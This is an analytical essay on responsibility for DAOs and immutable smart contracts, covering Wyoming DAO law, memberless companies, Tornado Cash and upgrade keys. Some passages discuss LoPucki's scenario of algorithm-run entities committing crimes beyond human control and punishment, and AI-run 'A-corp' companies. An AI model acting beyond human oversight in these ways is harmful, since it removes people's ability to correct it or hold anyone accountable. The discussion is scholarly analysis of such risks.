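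Voting also creates a problem for Kiener's account. He discusses cases in which each cause would have been enough alone, like the two fatal bullets, and cases in which the harm needed every cause. If 80% of the votes favoured the cheap oracle, a typical vote for it fits neither case, because it would not have been enough alone and the oracle would have won without it. Kiener says that even a tiny contribution does not excuse anyone from answering, which suggests that he would include the voters, but they could reasonably ask what they caused.

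If he does include them, 5,000 people each owe an explanation to 400 borrowers, or two million in total. Each borrower would receive 5,000 explanations, more than anyone would want to read. Tracing leads to the same 5,000 people, since each voter can point to an earlier decision that made no difference. Entanglement is also weak here, because a small investor is much less closely connected to the code than a parent is to a child.

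Everybody would be better off with one published explanation and one payment from the treasury, whether or not the organisation itself counts as responsible. Token-holders would still bear the cost, because a smaller treasury makes their tokens worth less.

The number of people who decide a vote is often smaller than it looks, as it was in MakerDAO's 38-vote ballot. A large token holder who could have changed the result has no right to escape blame by pointing to the thousands who could not. The public record of votes usually shows which wallets decided the result, though not always who owns them.

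### Do people with less choice feel less responsible?

Active responsibility depends partly on whether people feel that a system is theirs to look after. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth et al., 2026) examines how this feeling changes when software limits what a human supervisor can do. The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten short videos of a delivery drone running into trouble, such as bad weather, and had up to seven seconds each time to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the participant's group. The correct action was always available except in the final round, where every choice led to a crash so that all participants would experience a failure.

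Afterwards they rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale. People with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and felt they had known less and done less to cause the crash. There was no significant difference between having two actions and having six. Only the group with one action performed better than the others, choosing correctly more often and deciding faster. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI system's responsibility, but its results section reports a significant difference between having one action and having six.

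The setting resembles a DAO whose committee can only press a pause button. Participants given a single suggestion by the AI system could also refuse it, but refusing could not save the drone, and Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. Hardly anyone refused. A pause that really stopped the auction would be a second option, so the committee might feel as responsible as people with wider powers. Token-holders who can only approve a finished proposal or keep an oracle they know to be bad are closer to the participants who had a single suggestion.

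Participants who felt less responsible also did not clearly shift the responsibility to the developer. If people around a DAO behave in the same way, removing their options could reduce the responsibility that anyone feels. The evidence is thin, because the participants were amateurs who supervised an imaginary drone for an hour or less, with nothing at stake. The study also measured how responsible people felt, and people can be responsible without feeling it. A deployer who gives up the upgrade key might feel the same relief as the participants who had one button instead of six, but unlike them, the deployer chose to have fewer options.

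## Should the law treat such an organisation as a person?

The 400 borrowers who lost $624,000 to a false price may care more about getting their money back than about blame. They could sue the lending DAO itself if the law treated it as a legal person, an entity that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Wyoming has offered DAOs that status since 2021, and federal judges in California have been willing to treat unregistered DAOs as partnerships, whether or not their investors wanted to form one.

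### What legal personhood gives

*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) counts corporations, partnerships, trusts and government agencies as legal entities, but not ships, animals, trees or computer programs. The law regards a program as property, so the program can own things or sign contracts only through a legal entity.

In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) deliberately defines a legal person minimally, as anything to which the law can assign a right, a duty or a power, leaving aside constitutional rights such as free speech. This definition doesn't require the ability to tell right from wrong. A baby, for example, can inherit a house. *Lex Machina or Lex Humana?* (Jadhav and Sharma, 2025) makes a similar point using Hart's theory of law, on which something is a legal person if the legal system's own rules recognise it as one. So although Liquity's contracts are not moral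 agents, a legislature could let an organisation built on them own a building.

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they put in but do not owe its debts. The law can grant personhood without this further benefit. In the classic case, *Salomon v Salomon & Co* (1897), the House of Lords held that a company was separate from Mr Salomon even though he controlled its shares.

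Suppose the lending DAO has $200,000 in its treasury. The borrowers can sue it whether it is a company with limited liability or a general partnership. If it is a company, they can collect $500 each, and the token-holders' personal assets are protected. If it is a general partnership, which two or more people can form just by running a business together for profit, the borrowers can also pursue the partners' own savings for the remaining $424,000.

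### Wyoming's law

The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) made a DAO a type of limited liability company, or LLC. The founders file articles of organisation, put "DAO" or a similar label in the company's name, and identify the smart contracts that run it. They must also keep a registered agent in Wyoming to receive legal papers. The 2021 act let them choose between a "member managed" DAO and an "algorithmically managed" one, run by the smart contract. If they didn't choose, the law presumed the DAO was member managed.

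Legislators allowed the algorithmic kind to register only if someone could update or modify its smart contracts. It also needed at least one member, so even this version of the law did not provide for a company made of code alone.

The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) ended the two-way choice between management by members and management by algorithms. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's summary, *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*, explains that DAOs vary in how far members or algorithms manage them. A DAO's articles must now set out how its members will manage it and how much of that work they will leave to algorithms.

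| | Under the 2021 act | Since the 2022 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| **Management** | By members, or by the smart contract in an algorithmically managed DAO | By members, or by members together with smart contracts |
| **Upgrading** | A condition for algorithmically managed DAOs only | A condition for every smart contract a DAO uses |
| **No natural person in control** | Not a listed ground for dissolution | A ground for dissolution |
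| **All members have left** | Left to general LLC law | A ground for dissolution |
| **Going to court** | No special procedure | Any interested party can petition, and the court must dissolve the DAO if it finds a ground |

These rules still apply. Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-109*, a 2026 copy of the section on management, has the same wording on members and upgrading. Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-114* also still requires a DAO to dissolve when it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". CryptoSlate's legal profile, *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement*, confirmed in June 2026 that the statute was in force. The only later change it mentions is a 2023 amendment on how DAOs identify their smart contracts.

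Wyoming registers a DAO only if all its contracts can be upgraded. Liquity's first version could not have registered in 2021 and could not now, because nobody can upgrade it. The lending DAO in the false-price example would also fail, because its loan contracts are immutable. Wyoming therefore withholds this form of personhood from the DAOs that come closest to running by code alone, though they can still operate without it.

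Neither the 2021 act nor the 2022 amendment defines "control". Someone who holds the only upgrade key presumably has it. It is less clear whether a court would find that 5,000 token-holders with equal votes have it, since none of them can change anything alone. A DAO must also dissolve if it goes a year without approving a proposal or taking any action. A DAO designed to need no votes might therefore have to dissolve, unless its automatic loans and auctions count as actions.

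Under these rules, unless the founders provide otherwise, members need only act in good faith and have no fiduciary duty, which is the duty to put the organisation's interests before one's own. If the articles and the smart contract conflict, the smart contract prevails on most matters. If a DAO's documents don't explain how people join, anyone who buys a token with voting or economic rights becomes a member. The statute thus comes close to making code the law between members, including some who have never read it, but it doesn't make the code binding on outsiders harmed by the DAO.

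In 2024 Wyoming created a legal form for nonprofit groups of at least 100 members. In *The Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act, Section-by-Section*, the lawyer Byrne explains that such an association can sue and be sued in its own name, and that a judgment against it is not a judgment against its members. He calls it a quasi-corporation because it has key features of a corporation without formally being a legal person. Its smart contracts can serve as the agreement between members, without an English version. Byrne warns that members' protection from liability covers claims in contract and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), but may not extend to actions by regulators or prosecutors.

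### A company with no members

Wyoming's rule on human control is an obstacle to a scheme that Bayern (2014) proposed years earlier. A founder sets up an LLC with herself as its only member. She has it adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a particular program decides, and transfers the program and any equipment to the company. She then resigns, leaving the company with no members. It keeps its property and contracts, and the agreement still binds it to the program's decisions.

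The program needn't be intelligent. Bayern's examples include a simple online broker of computing services. If the founder worries that nobody will be there to respond to a lawsuit, she can hire a lawyer in advance with authority only to defend the company.

Bayern's main critic on the legal details is Matthew Scherer, who argues that courts would not let the company survive the founder's resignation. By Bayern's account, Scherer relies partly on definitions. New York's statute, for instance, describes an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and such statutes refer throughout to members and managers. He also thinks legislators cannot have intended a result as absurd as a company with nobody in it.

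Bayern replies that a definition cannot override a statute's operative provisions. New York's own law provides for periods when a company has no members, and Virginia lets founders create a company before it has any members. Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads it as allowing the operating agreement to change that period. A dissolved company also continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs, sometimes for years.

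Bayern answers the charge of absurdity by imagining that a company controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out about the robot and go to court. He asks whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money too, and what wrong the neighbours have suffered. If the robot's company did something harmful, a court could deal with the harm, as it would with any other company. This is a good argument against undoing past sales, but a weaker one for letting the company carry on, since a judge could leave the sale alone and still order the company to find a member or close.

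Bayern suggests other routes in case courts insist that a company have members. The founder could create two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and resign from both. Or she could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to agree before anyone can overrule the program, and pay 20 of them to promise always to vote no. Any change would then get at most 980 votes, which is too few to pass. In a short version of his argument, written for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks how a company with no members differs from one with thousands who have no power.

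LoPucki doubts that the statutes allow a company with no members, but he accepts the pair of LLCs. He also tried something similar with a corporation, which Bayern had thought impossible because corporations need human directors. LoPucki registered BA 230 Corporation in Delaware with a certificate that gave it no board and put an LLC in charge. The state granted the charter, but a court might take a different view if somebody challenged it.

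Wyoming's DAO rules would provide grounds for dissolving the companies in most of these arrangements. The founder's resignation as last member is now a ground for dissolution. Two LLCs that own each other have members, but no natural person controls either, and the same is probably true of the company with 1,000 strangers. Any interested party can also petition a court, which partly answers Bayern's question about who could object.

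But the rules apply only to LLCs that register as DAOs. A founder could set up an ordinary LLC and not disclose the program, because operating agreements are private. Other states normally defer to the state where a company registered on how it is governed internally, so Bayern needs only one state to accept his reading. LoPucki thinks some state or country always will, because governments earn money by registering companies and compete for the business. In the mid-2000s, fees and taxes from registering companies brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue.

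### Unregistered DAOs in court

If a DAO has not registered, a court has to decide its legal status. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of derivatives, sued Ooki DAO for offering leveraged trading without registration. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 a federal court in California entered a default judgment against it. The court held that Ooki DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act and imposed a penalty of $643,542. A default judgment is weaker guidance than a contested one.

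In the same year, another federal court in California considered a claim against bZx DAO, Ooki DAO's predecessor. According to Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*, the court held that the complaint adequately alleged a general partnership that people could sue.

Andrew Samuels bought Lido DAO's LDO tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss about a month later. He then sued Lido and four venture capital investors, claiming that the tokens were unregistered securities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025). He did not claim to have bought his tokens from any of them. According to Midpage's case summary, *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the defendants argued that Lido was just software and could not be sued.

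In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that argument. The complaint described an organisation with more than 70 employees and alleged that three of its investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, had helped to run it. The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* quotes the judge's reasoning that Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz had plausibly "jointly carried on the DAO's business for profit" by taking part in governance. The headline overstates the ruling, because the judge did not find anyone liable. He was deciding whether the case could continue, so he took the allegations as true.

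Miles Jennings of Andreessen Horowitz called the ruling a "huge blow" to decentralised governance and warned that even posting in a forum could now make someone liable for what other members do (The Daily Hodl, 2024). His firm was a defendant, and the allegations against it went well beyond a forum post. The law firm Dynamis LLP's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* notes that the complaint accused three investors of influencing decisions and contributing expertise, but did not accuse the fourth, Robot Ventures, of active involvement. The judge dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures, so buying tokens was not enough by itself to make an investor liable, at least on these allegations. Jennings still has a point about people who do more than buy tokens but less than the three investors allegedly did. A small holder who votes twice a year, for example, cannot easily tell whether that makes her a partner.

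### Whom does this reach when nobody votes?

Ooki DAO and Lido DAO both had voters. If a DAO has none, it is hard to identify anyone carrying on its business. Liquity's borrowers and savers each look after their own money, and its website operators run separate businesses. A token-holder who received a share of fees but had nothing to vote on would be in much the same position as Robot Ventures. Liquity AG is a company and can be sued directly for its own conduct, but that doesn't make it a partner of everyone who uses the contracts.

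The people most likely to count as partners are those who built and launched the DAO together, particularly if they still collect fees from it. They probably were partners while they were building it, unless they had set up a company. It is an open question whether they still carry on a business after giving up every key, and the argument that the DAO is just software is much stronger then than it was for an organisation with 70 employees.

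The partnership approach therefore fits moral responsibility badly. In the false-price example, a small token-holder who voted against the cheap oracle deserves no blame. Yet her vote is evidence that she took part in governance, so as a partner she could owe the borrowers far more than her tokens were worth, while someone who never looked at the proposal might owe nothing. The approach also gives founders a reason to abolish voting, which would leave victims with the fewest people to sue in the cases where nobody can correct the code. Victims would then have to sue the author, the auditor or the deployer for negligence, and prove that each had been careless.

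### A defendant with money, or a shield for founders?

The moral case for personhood starts from the victims. If the lending DAO had made its loan contracts upgradeable and registered in Wyoming, the borrowers would have a named defendant, an agent to receive the legal papers and a treasury to claim against. They wouldn't need to prove which of several people with invented names had made the mistake. Ordinary token-holders would also gain, because they could vote without risking their homes. LoPucki quotes a 2010 article by Bert-Jaap Koops and colleagues, who found that most writers on the subject expected limited personhood with strict liability to become a good solution sooner or later. Under strict liability, the entity pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless.

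The argument against legal personhood is that founders can use the company to avoid liability. LoPucki lists this among the motives for creating an entity run by an algorithm. A founder could give a program a general goal, such as maximising returns, then transfer the program to a company and give up control. If the program later arranged a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder had intended it, and could charge her only with recklessness in launching the program.

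That tactic works less well with fixed code, because the program does what its author wrote. Limited liability also does not normally protect people from claims over their own wrongdoing. A deployer who ignored the auditor's warning could still face a lawsuit for negligence even if the DAO were a company. Limited liability mainly protects passive investors and outvoted members, who have done the least to deserve a large bill.

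A more practical worry is that the company might have no money. Wyoming's DAO supplement doesn't require a DAO to keep a reserve or buy insurance. If the founders pay the fees out to themselves each week, the borrowers may win their case and collect nothing. Personhood is much easier to defend if limited liability depends on the DAO holding enough money to cover a foreseeable accident. The lending DAO would have needed at least $624,000.

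Someone must also be able to pay money out of the treasury. If the treasury is an immutable contract with no instruction for paying damages, a court could award the borrowers all the ether in it and they would still receive nothing. Wyoming's requirement that contracts be upgradeable helps if someone within the court's reach holds the key. It also exposes borrowers to whoever holds that key, a risk that some of them chose immutable contracts to avoid. Even so, it is reasonable to ask a founder who wants the privilege of limited liability to leave someone able to pay the organisation's debts.

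### Punishing an organisation that fears nothing

Damages compensate victims, while punishment is usually meant to deter the offender and others or to express condemnation. LoPucki doubts that punishment can serve these purposes for what he calls an algorithmic entity, a legal entity run by an algorithm, with no human taking part in its decisions or able to modify it. He expects such an entity to do best in crime because it would be harder to catch than a human criminal and "impossible to punish". One of his examples is a broker that matches assassins with customers and launders its fees through shell companies.

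Bayern sees few dangers in allowing such entities, because if one person is willing to lend a program a company, the program can already do nearly everything such an entity could. LoPucki answers that the person makes a difference, because almost anyone would refuse to do some things, and the state can threaten them with prison, or their family and friends can shame them. A program has no such limits unless somebody builds them in. It is also easy to copy. If the same program controls companies in three countries, a court that revokes one company's charter does nothing to the other two. A human criminal who wanted three independent companies would have to recruit and trust other people to run them.

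LoPucki was thinking mainly of artificial intelligence, and part of his warning does not apply to a DAO with fixed rules. A lending contract will not start arranging assassinations because they are profitable. Somebody would have to write the code for a murder market, and that person can fear prison. His point about deterrence applies even more strongly to such a DAO than to AI. A profit-seeking AI system might treat an expected fine as a cost and avoid it, without fearing anything, but RAI's formula would produce the same rate under any threat of a fine.

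Proposals for companies run by AI systems are meant to use that difference. Arbel (2026) proposes an "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. The company would hold the computing power and other resources that the systems need for their goals, which would give the systems a reason to protect its assets and to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Arbel predicts that such companies would respond rationally to the threat of liability, but this depends on the systems being able to anticipate a lawsuit and change what they do.

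Punishing an ordinary company works largely through people. A fine reduces profits, shareholders complain, and managers change their methods or lose their jobs. A DAO with active voters could respond similarly, but if nobody can change the rules, a fine just removes money. Most of the assets in a lending contract belong to borrowers and savers, who would lose their deposits over someone else's decision. Dissolution could take away a DAO's legal name, bank account and right to sue, but its smart contracts would go on lending, and an unregistered DAO has no charter to lose.

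A penalty can still take away profits from wrongdoing and warn other founders, as the judgment against Ooki DAO may have done. But it can deter people only while they still have a choice. If a contract cannot be changed after release, the law has to deter its deployer before then, which it could do by requiring the deployer to fund a reserve or face strict liability for foreseeable harm. A deployer who expects to pay for losses caused by a false price has a reason to add a second oracle, which the contract will then use automatically.

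## Is it wrong to build an organisation that nobody can stop?

A deployer who gives up the last upgrade key makes an irreversible decision for everyone who will ever use the contract. Many builders regard this as the honest thing to do because it leaves them no power over other people's money, but it also means they cannot help if the money goes missing.

### What users gain

If the founder of the lending DAO keeps its upgrade key, she could rewrite the contract so that every deposit goes to her. Even if she is honest, a thief could steal the key, an official could order her to freeze a critic's ether, or somebody could threaten her until she hands it over. Passing the key to the token-holders protects users from the founder, but then a majority can change the rules to suit itself. Once the key no longer exists, bribing or threatening the founder achieves nothing, so she is safer too.

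Users can also find it hard to learn who holds a key. THORChain, a service for swapping currencies between blockchains, describes itself as decentralised. According to Mint's *The shadowy crypto services helping the Binance hackers launder stolen billions*, investors in a lending service built on THORChain sued its two founders in 2025. They alleged that the founders had a master key, and that one of them, John-Paul Thorbjornsen, had used it to try to save the lending service from collapse. The other, Chad Barraford, denies the claims, and Thorbjornsen says developers have since removed the key. An expert can confirm that an immutable contract has no key by reading it, which is easier than finding out whether a key holder is honest.

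Users of an immutable contract still have to trust whoever wrote it, because nobody can correct a programming error, even after a thief has found it.

### Power without intelligence

Kolber thinks people worry too much about how clever machines are and too little about how hard it is to overrule them. He uses "artificial responsibility" to mean a machine's ability to control important matters when humans have little chance to veto its decisions or take back control. Bitcoin is his main example. Its software is too simple for most people to call intelligent, yet it moves billions of dollars with no person, bank or government in charge.

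On this view, the danger grows with the power people give to code before anyone can intervene. An immutable raffle with a $50 prize can do little harm, however badly it is written. Kolber imagines DAOs that run hotels and self-driving cars, where a mistake could lock guests out of their rooms or send passengers off a bridge. The hotel is less frightening because a locksmith can force the door whatever the software does. If ether is trapped in an immutable contract, only the operators of the blockchain can rescue it. Ethereum's operators did so in 2016, but Kolber doubts that they would easily agree to do it again.

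*Not-So-Smart Blockchain Contracts and Artificial Responsibility* argues that an unqualified commitment to "the code is the contract" increases artificial responsibility. Someone who holds that view may leave a harmful contract running even when they could stop it.

Crimes can continue for the same reasons as errors. Cerna's *Back to Quo Warranto* compares DAOs with early English corporations. In the 1630s the Crown tried to recall the charter of the company that governed Massachusetts, and failed partly because the company's leaders had taken the document across the Atlantic. A modern government keeps copies of a company's papers and can ask another country to extradite its directors. Neither measure would stop a DAO's contracts from running after a court has dissolved it. Cerna adds that if too many token-holders have stopped voting, even the members may be unable to close a DAO and can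 then only walk away from it.

Kolber asks people to think carefully about giving control to machines, but he does not say how much control is too much. The hardest real case so far is a service that worked as its designers intended.

### Tornado Cash

Ethereum's record is public, so an employee paid in ether may be showing her employer how she spends her salary. Tan and colleagues mention ConstitutionDAO, a group that raised money to bid for a copy of the US Constitution. Everyone could see how much was in its treasury, which put it at a disadvantage in the auction.

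Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where funds came from. Suppose 100 people each pay one ether into a shared pool, and each later withdraws one ether to a new address. The public record shows 100 deposits and 100 withdrawals, but not which withdrawal belongs to which depositor. Every user's privacy depends on the other users, so honest depositors help hide thieves' transactions, whether they want to or not.

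According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the people behind Tornado Cash irrevocably removed anyone's ability to control its mixing code. After that, nobody, including them, could refuse a deposit. A developer can give up control this way by transferring the upgrade key to an address that nobody can use.

Thieves used the pools heavily. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports the authorities' estimate that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion there since 2019, much of it for the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers. American prosecutors later alleged a smaller sum, over $1 billion, and a Dutch court put it at $2.2 billion. The number of people who had honest reasons is even harder to estimate, because a service that hides its users leaves little evidence of why they used it. But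 Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* reports that the US Treasury, which had treated Tornado Cash as a threat, told Congress in 2026 that mixers can serve legitimate financial privacy.

The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, put Tornado Cash on its blacklist in August 2022. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains that the listing covered the website and blockchain addresses, and barred Americans from any dealings with the service. The listing could not stop the service's contracts from running. Six users sued, lost, and appealed.

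On 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled in their favour. The law behind the sanctions let the Treasury block "property". According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the court held that the immutable contracts were not property because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

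The judges accepted that criminals misuse the service, and they were interpreting one word in a statute. Their reasoning would make a strange moral principle: the harder a thing is to stop, the less anyone may do about it. The ruling could still influence designers, because it gives a founder who fears sanctions a reason to give up every key. BCLP notes that it would probably not protect a DAO that keeps some control over its service.

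### The developers on trial

The authorities could still prosecute people. Three developers have faced charges.

| Developer | Charges and verdicts | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| **Roman Storm** | A New York jury convicted him in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on money laundering or sanctions charges | The judge has yet to rule on his request for acquittal, and has set a retrial on the other two charges for 26 April 2027 |
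| **Alexey Pertsev** | A Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison | In April 2026 his lawyer was considering an appeal based on the Fifth Circuit's ruling |
| **Roman Semenov** | US authorities indicted him in August 2023 | His case is still open |

Storm faces up to five years in prison for the conviction and up to 40 more if a second jury convicts him on both remaining charges, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash*. Prosecutors had asked for a retrial in October 2026, but holding one made little sense while the judge was considering whether the first conviction could stand.

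The main question at a hearing in April 2026 was what Storm had done wrong. Judge Katherine Polk Failla asked whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. The prosecutor said no, but when she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that this could be. Prosecutors say Storm kept updating the service and collected millions in fees, knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports the defence's answer that maintaining a lawful tool for ordinary people does not make him an accomplice of the criminals who also use it. His lawyers rely on a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that an internet provider could not be held liable for its customers' copyright infringement just for knowing about it. The provider had to intend the infringement, for instance by encouraging it or by offering a service tailored to it.

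The Dutch judge called Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, "a tool intended for criminals". That seems too strong, because it can also hide an honest person's salary. People who print banknotes also know that thieves will use them. But $100 million in hundred-dollar bills weighs about a tonne, which limits how much a thief can move, whereas a thief can send the same sum through a mixer from a laptop.

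The developers could not shut the pools after the thieves arrived because the contracts were immutable. That is a good excuse for leaving the pools open, but not for anything the developers went on doing by choice. If Storm knew whose money was passing through, he could have stopped working on the service and refused the fees. This might have prevented little, but nobody forced him to profit. Whether it was wrong to release the contracts in the first place is harder to judge, and depends on what the developers could have achieved by keeping a key.

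### What surviving keys can do

In February 2022 a thief took 120,000 ether, worth about $325 million, from Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains. Blockworks' *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million* describes how the trading firm Jump Crypto, which had helped develop Wormhole, replaced the ether with its own money. The thief later deposited some of the proceeds through a service called Oasis.app and borrowed Dai against them.

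Oasis had kept an administrator's key, split between several people. According to a company statement quoted by ForkLog, the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis on 21 February 2023 to take "all necessary steps" to recover the assets. Friendly hackers had recently told Oasis about a flaw in the key's design, and the company used it to remove the assets from the thief's control. Oasis said in its defence that it had kept the access only to protect users in an attack (CoinDesk, 2023). Smith estimated in *Jump Executes Counter Exploit Against Wormhole Exploiter* that the operation moved $225 million in assets and brought in about $140 million after the thief's loan was repaid. He thought Jump had probably received the money, though the firm had not confirmed this.

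Many people celebrated, but others were alarmed. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Oasis rewrites the rules for Jump Crypto* reports that some called the upgradeable contract a "backdoor", and that one trader asked what a government might make the company do. In this case a court had considered the matter and the target was a thief. But Oasis could presumably have used the same access against an honest customer, and a criminal who found the flaw first might have done the same.

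A much larger theft in October 2026 allowed a direct comparison. Hackers took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, and US authorities blamed North Korea, which denies it. The issuers of some of the stolen tokens had the power to freeze them, and froze about $2.85 billion. The FBI also asked the operators of THORChain to block the thieves' addresses. Howcroft reported in *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* that more than $600 million had passed through THORChain by late November, although some of that money may have been counted twice. One research firm estimated that THORChain had earned up to $1 million in fees from it.

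Barraford answered that 98% of trading on THORChain served people's financial freedom, and that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. He has a point about criminals going elsewhere, since the launderers also moved $342 million through another service that hides the origin of bitcoin. But the fact that criminals have other options does not excuse a service for helping them.

The claim that nobody can stop THORChain is also doubtful. Barraford says its code has no means of blocking a particular customer, but the owners of the about 100 computers that run the network could switch them off or install software that blocks listed addresses, much as Bitcoin's pool operators changed branches in 2013. A former FBI analyst told the Wall Street Journal that such services are "highly centralized" and only use the language of decentralisation. If he is right, the operators are able to act but refuse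 to, and they need to justify that refusal.

### Can approval before launch count as control?

Meaningful human control became prominent in the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics argued that having a soldier press a button was not enough. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two conditions for such control. The tracking condition is that a system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition is that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it. The paper is about AI agents, so applying its account to smart contracts is an extension.

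A single approval before launch can satisfy the tracing condition, at least for a time. People can trace a contract's actions to a deployer who has tested it with false prices, understands the results and gives his name. But he must actually understand the contract, and The DAO's developers missed the flaw in their own code. Once the deployer is gone, the approval no longer satisfies the condition.

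Tracking is the harder condition to meet. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to a particular act, from distal ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car might brake and change lanes perfectly, yet ignore its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A lending contract responds to the proximal reason for a sale, since it would not sell the ether if the price were higher. The distal reasons include repaying savers and treating borrowers fairly. In March 2020, MakerDAO's auctions followed every rule but still failed the borrowers. MakerDAO's voters could change the rules afterwards, but an immutable contract would fail in the same way the next time the network was congested.

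Baum and colleagues think people can exercise control in advance. In their example, a research leader has an AI agent that handles her correspondence. She would lose the benefit of having an agent if she had to approve every message, so she sets rules and values for it beforehand. She also specifies when it must refer a matter to her, and she reads its records afterwards and revises her instructions. Someone who deploys an immutable contract also writes instructions in advance, but cannot revise them later.

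The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning for next time. Someone who deploys an unstoppable contract can do the first two, and can monitor it more easily than a bank because the record is public. But they cannot intervene, and they can apply what they learn only to a new contract. So approval before launch amounts to meaningful control only if they have foreseen every reason that should affect what the contract does. That is plausible for a contract that releases a small gift on a fixed date, but not for one that keeps lending millions during market crashes.

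Defenders of immutability can reply that each user has some control, since a saver who dislikes the rules can withdraw her ether. Her reasons then do affect what happens to it. But the option to withdraw helps only people who have something in the contract and are awake to act. Tornado Cash let its depositors, including thieves, withdraw when they wished, but the thieves' victims had nothing in it to withdraw. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the theory leaves open whose reasons a system ought to track.

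Cerna proposes a legal duty to keep every DAO under the meaningful control of identified people, which would go further than Wyoming's rule that registered DAOs must be upgradeable. Cerna would also require the code to respond automatically to events such as court decisions. But a smart contract would need an oracle to supply those decisions, and somebody would have to choose which countries' courts counted. Anyone who could feed the contract a false judgment would have power over the DAO similar to that of someone holding an upgrade key.

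### What is an upgrade key worth?

A simple calculation helps show when a key protects users and when it endangers them. Suppose a fund whose code nobody can change holds $100 million, and each year there is a 2% chance that a thief will exploit the code and take everything. The expected loss is $2 million a year.

Now suppose the fund has an upgrade key that would save 60% of any stolen money. The expected loss from such thefts falls to $800,000. But there is also a 0.5% chance each year that the holder, or someone who steals the key, will use it to take the whole fund, which adds $500,000. The total is $1.3 million, so the key is worth having. In general, it is worth having if

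yearly risk of misuse < yearly risk of theft × share of the money the key would save

With these numbers the right-hand side is 2% × 60%, or 1.2%.

| | Expected loss through the code | Expected loss through the key | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No key** | $2.0 million | None | $2.0 million |
| **Key with 0.5% risk of misuse** | $0.8 million | $0.5 million | $1.3 million |
| **Key with 1.2% risk of misuse** | $0.8 million | $1.2 million | $2.0 million |
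| **Key with 0.5% risk, saving only 45%** | $1.1 million | $0.5 million | $1.6 million |

The last row uses roughly the share of the Binance money that issuers froze. The Oasis recovery was worth about 43% of the stolen ether's value at the time of the theft, or 73% of its value a year later, after the price had fallen. So 60% is a plausible guess, but these are successes that made the news, and using a typical key may well recover less.

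The risks are much harder to estimate. A misuse with a 1.2% yearly chance happens once in 83 years on average, and one with a 0.5% chance once in 200. Ethereum only started in 2015, so no fund on it has a long enough history for anyone to tell these two rates apart. The risks also depend on the fund's size, because thieves look for large targets and a key-holder who would never steal $1 million might be tempted by $100 million.

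The calculation also leaves out moral considerations. It treats a dollar lost through a bug and a dollar taken by a trusted founder as equally bad, although many people would rather risk an accident than a betrayal. It leaves out misuse of the key that takes no money, such as freezing a dissident's savings, and the benefits of using the key to correct unfair rules or a faulty oracle. It also counts only the fund's own losses. If a mixer kept its depositors' ether safe for decades, the calculation would show no benefit from a key, even if people elsewhere lost billions to thieves who used the mixer.

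### Delays, expiring keys and split keys

A designer can limit what a key-holder can do, commonly by delaying every change to the rules, say by seven days, so that users can see it coming and leave. If they withdrew 80% of the fund before a malicious change took effect, the expected loss through the key would fall from $500,000 to $100,000. But a thief who exploits the code may need only minutes, so a delayed key might save little of the money. If it saved 10% of what was stolen, the total expected loss would be $1.9 million, only slightly better than with no key.

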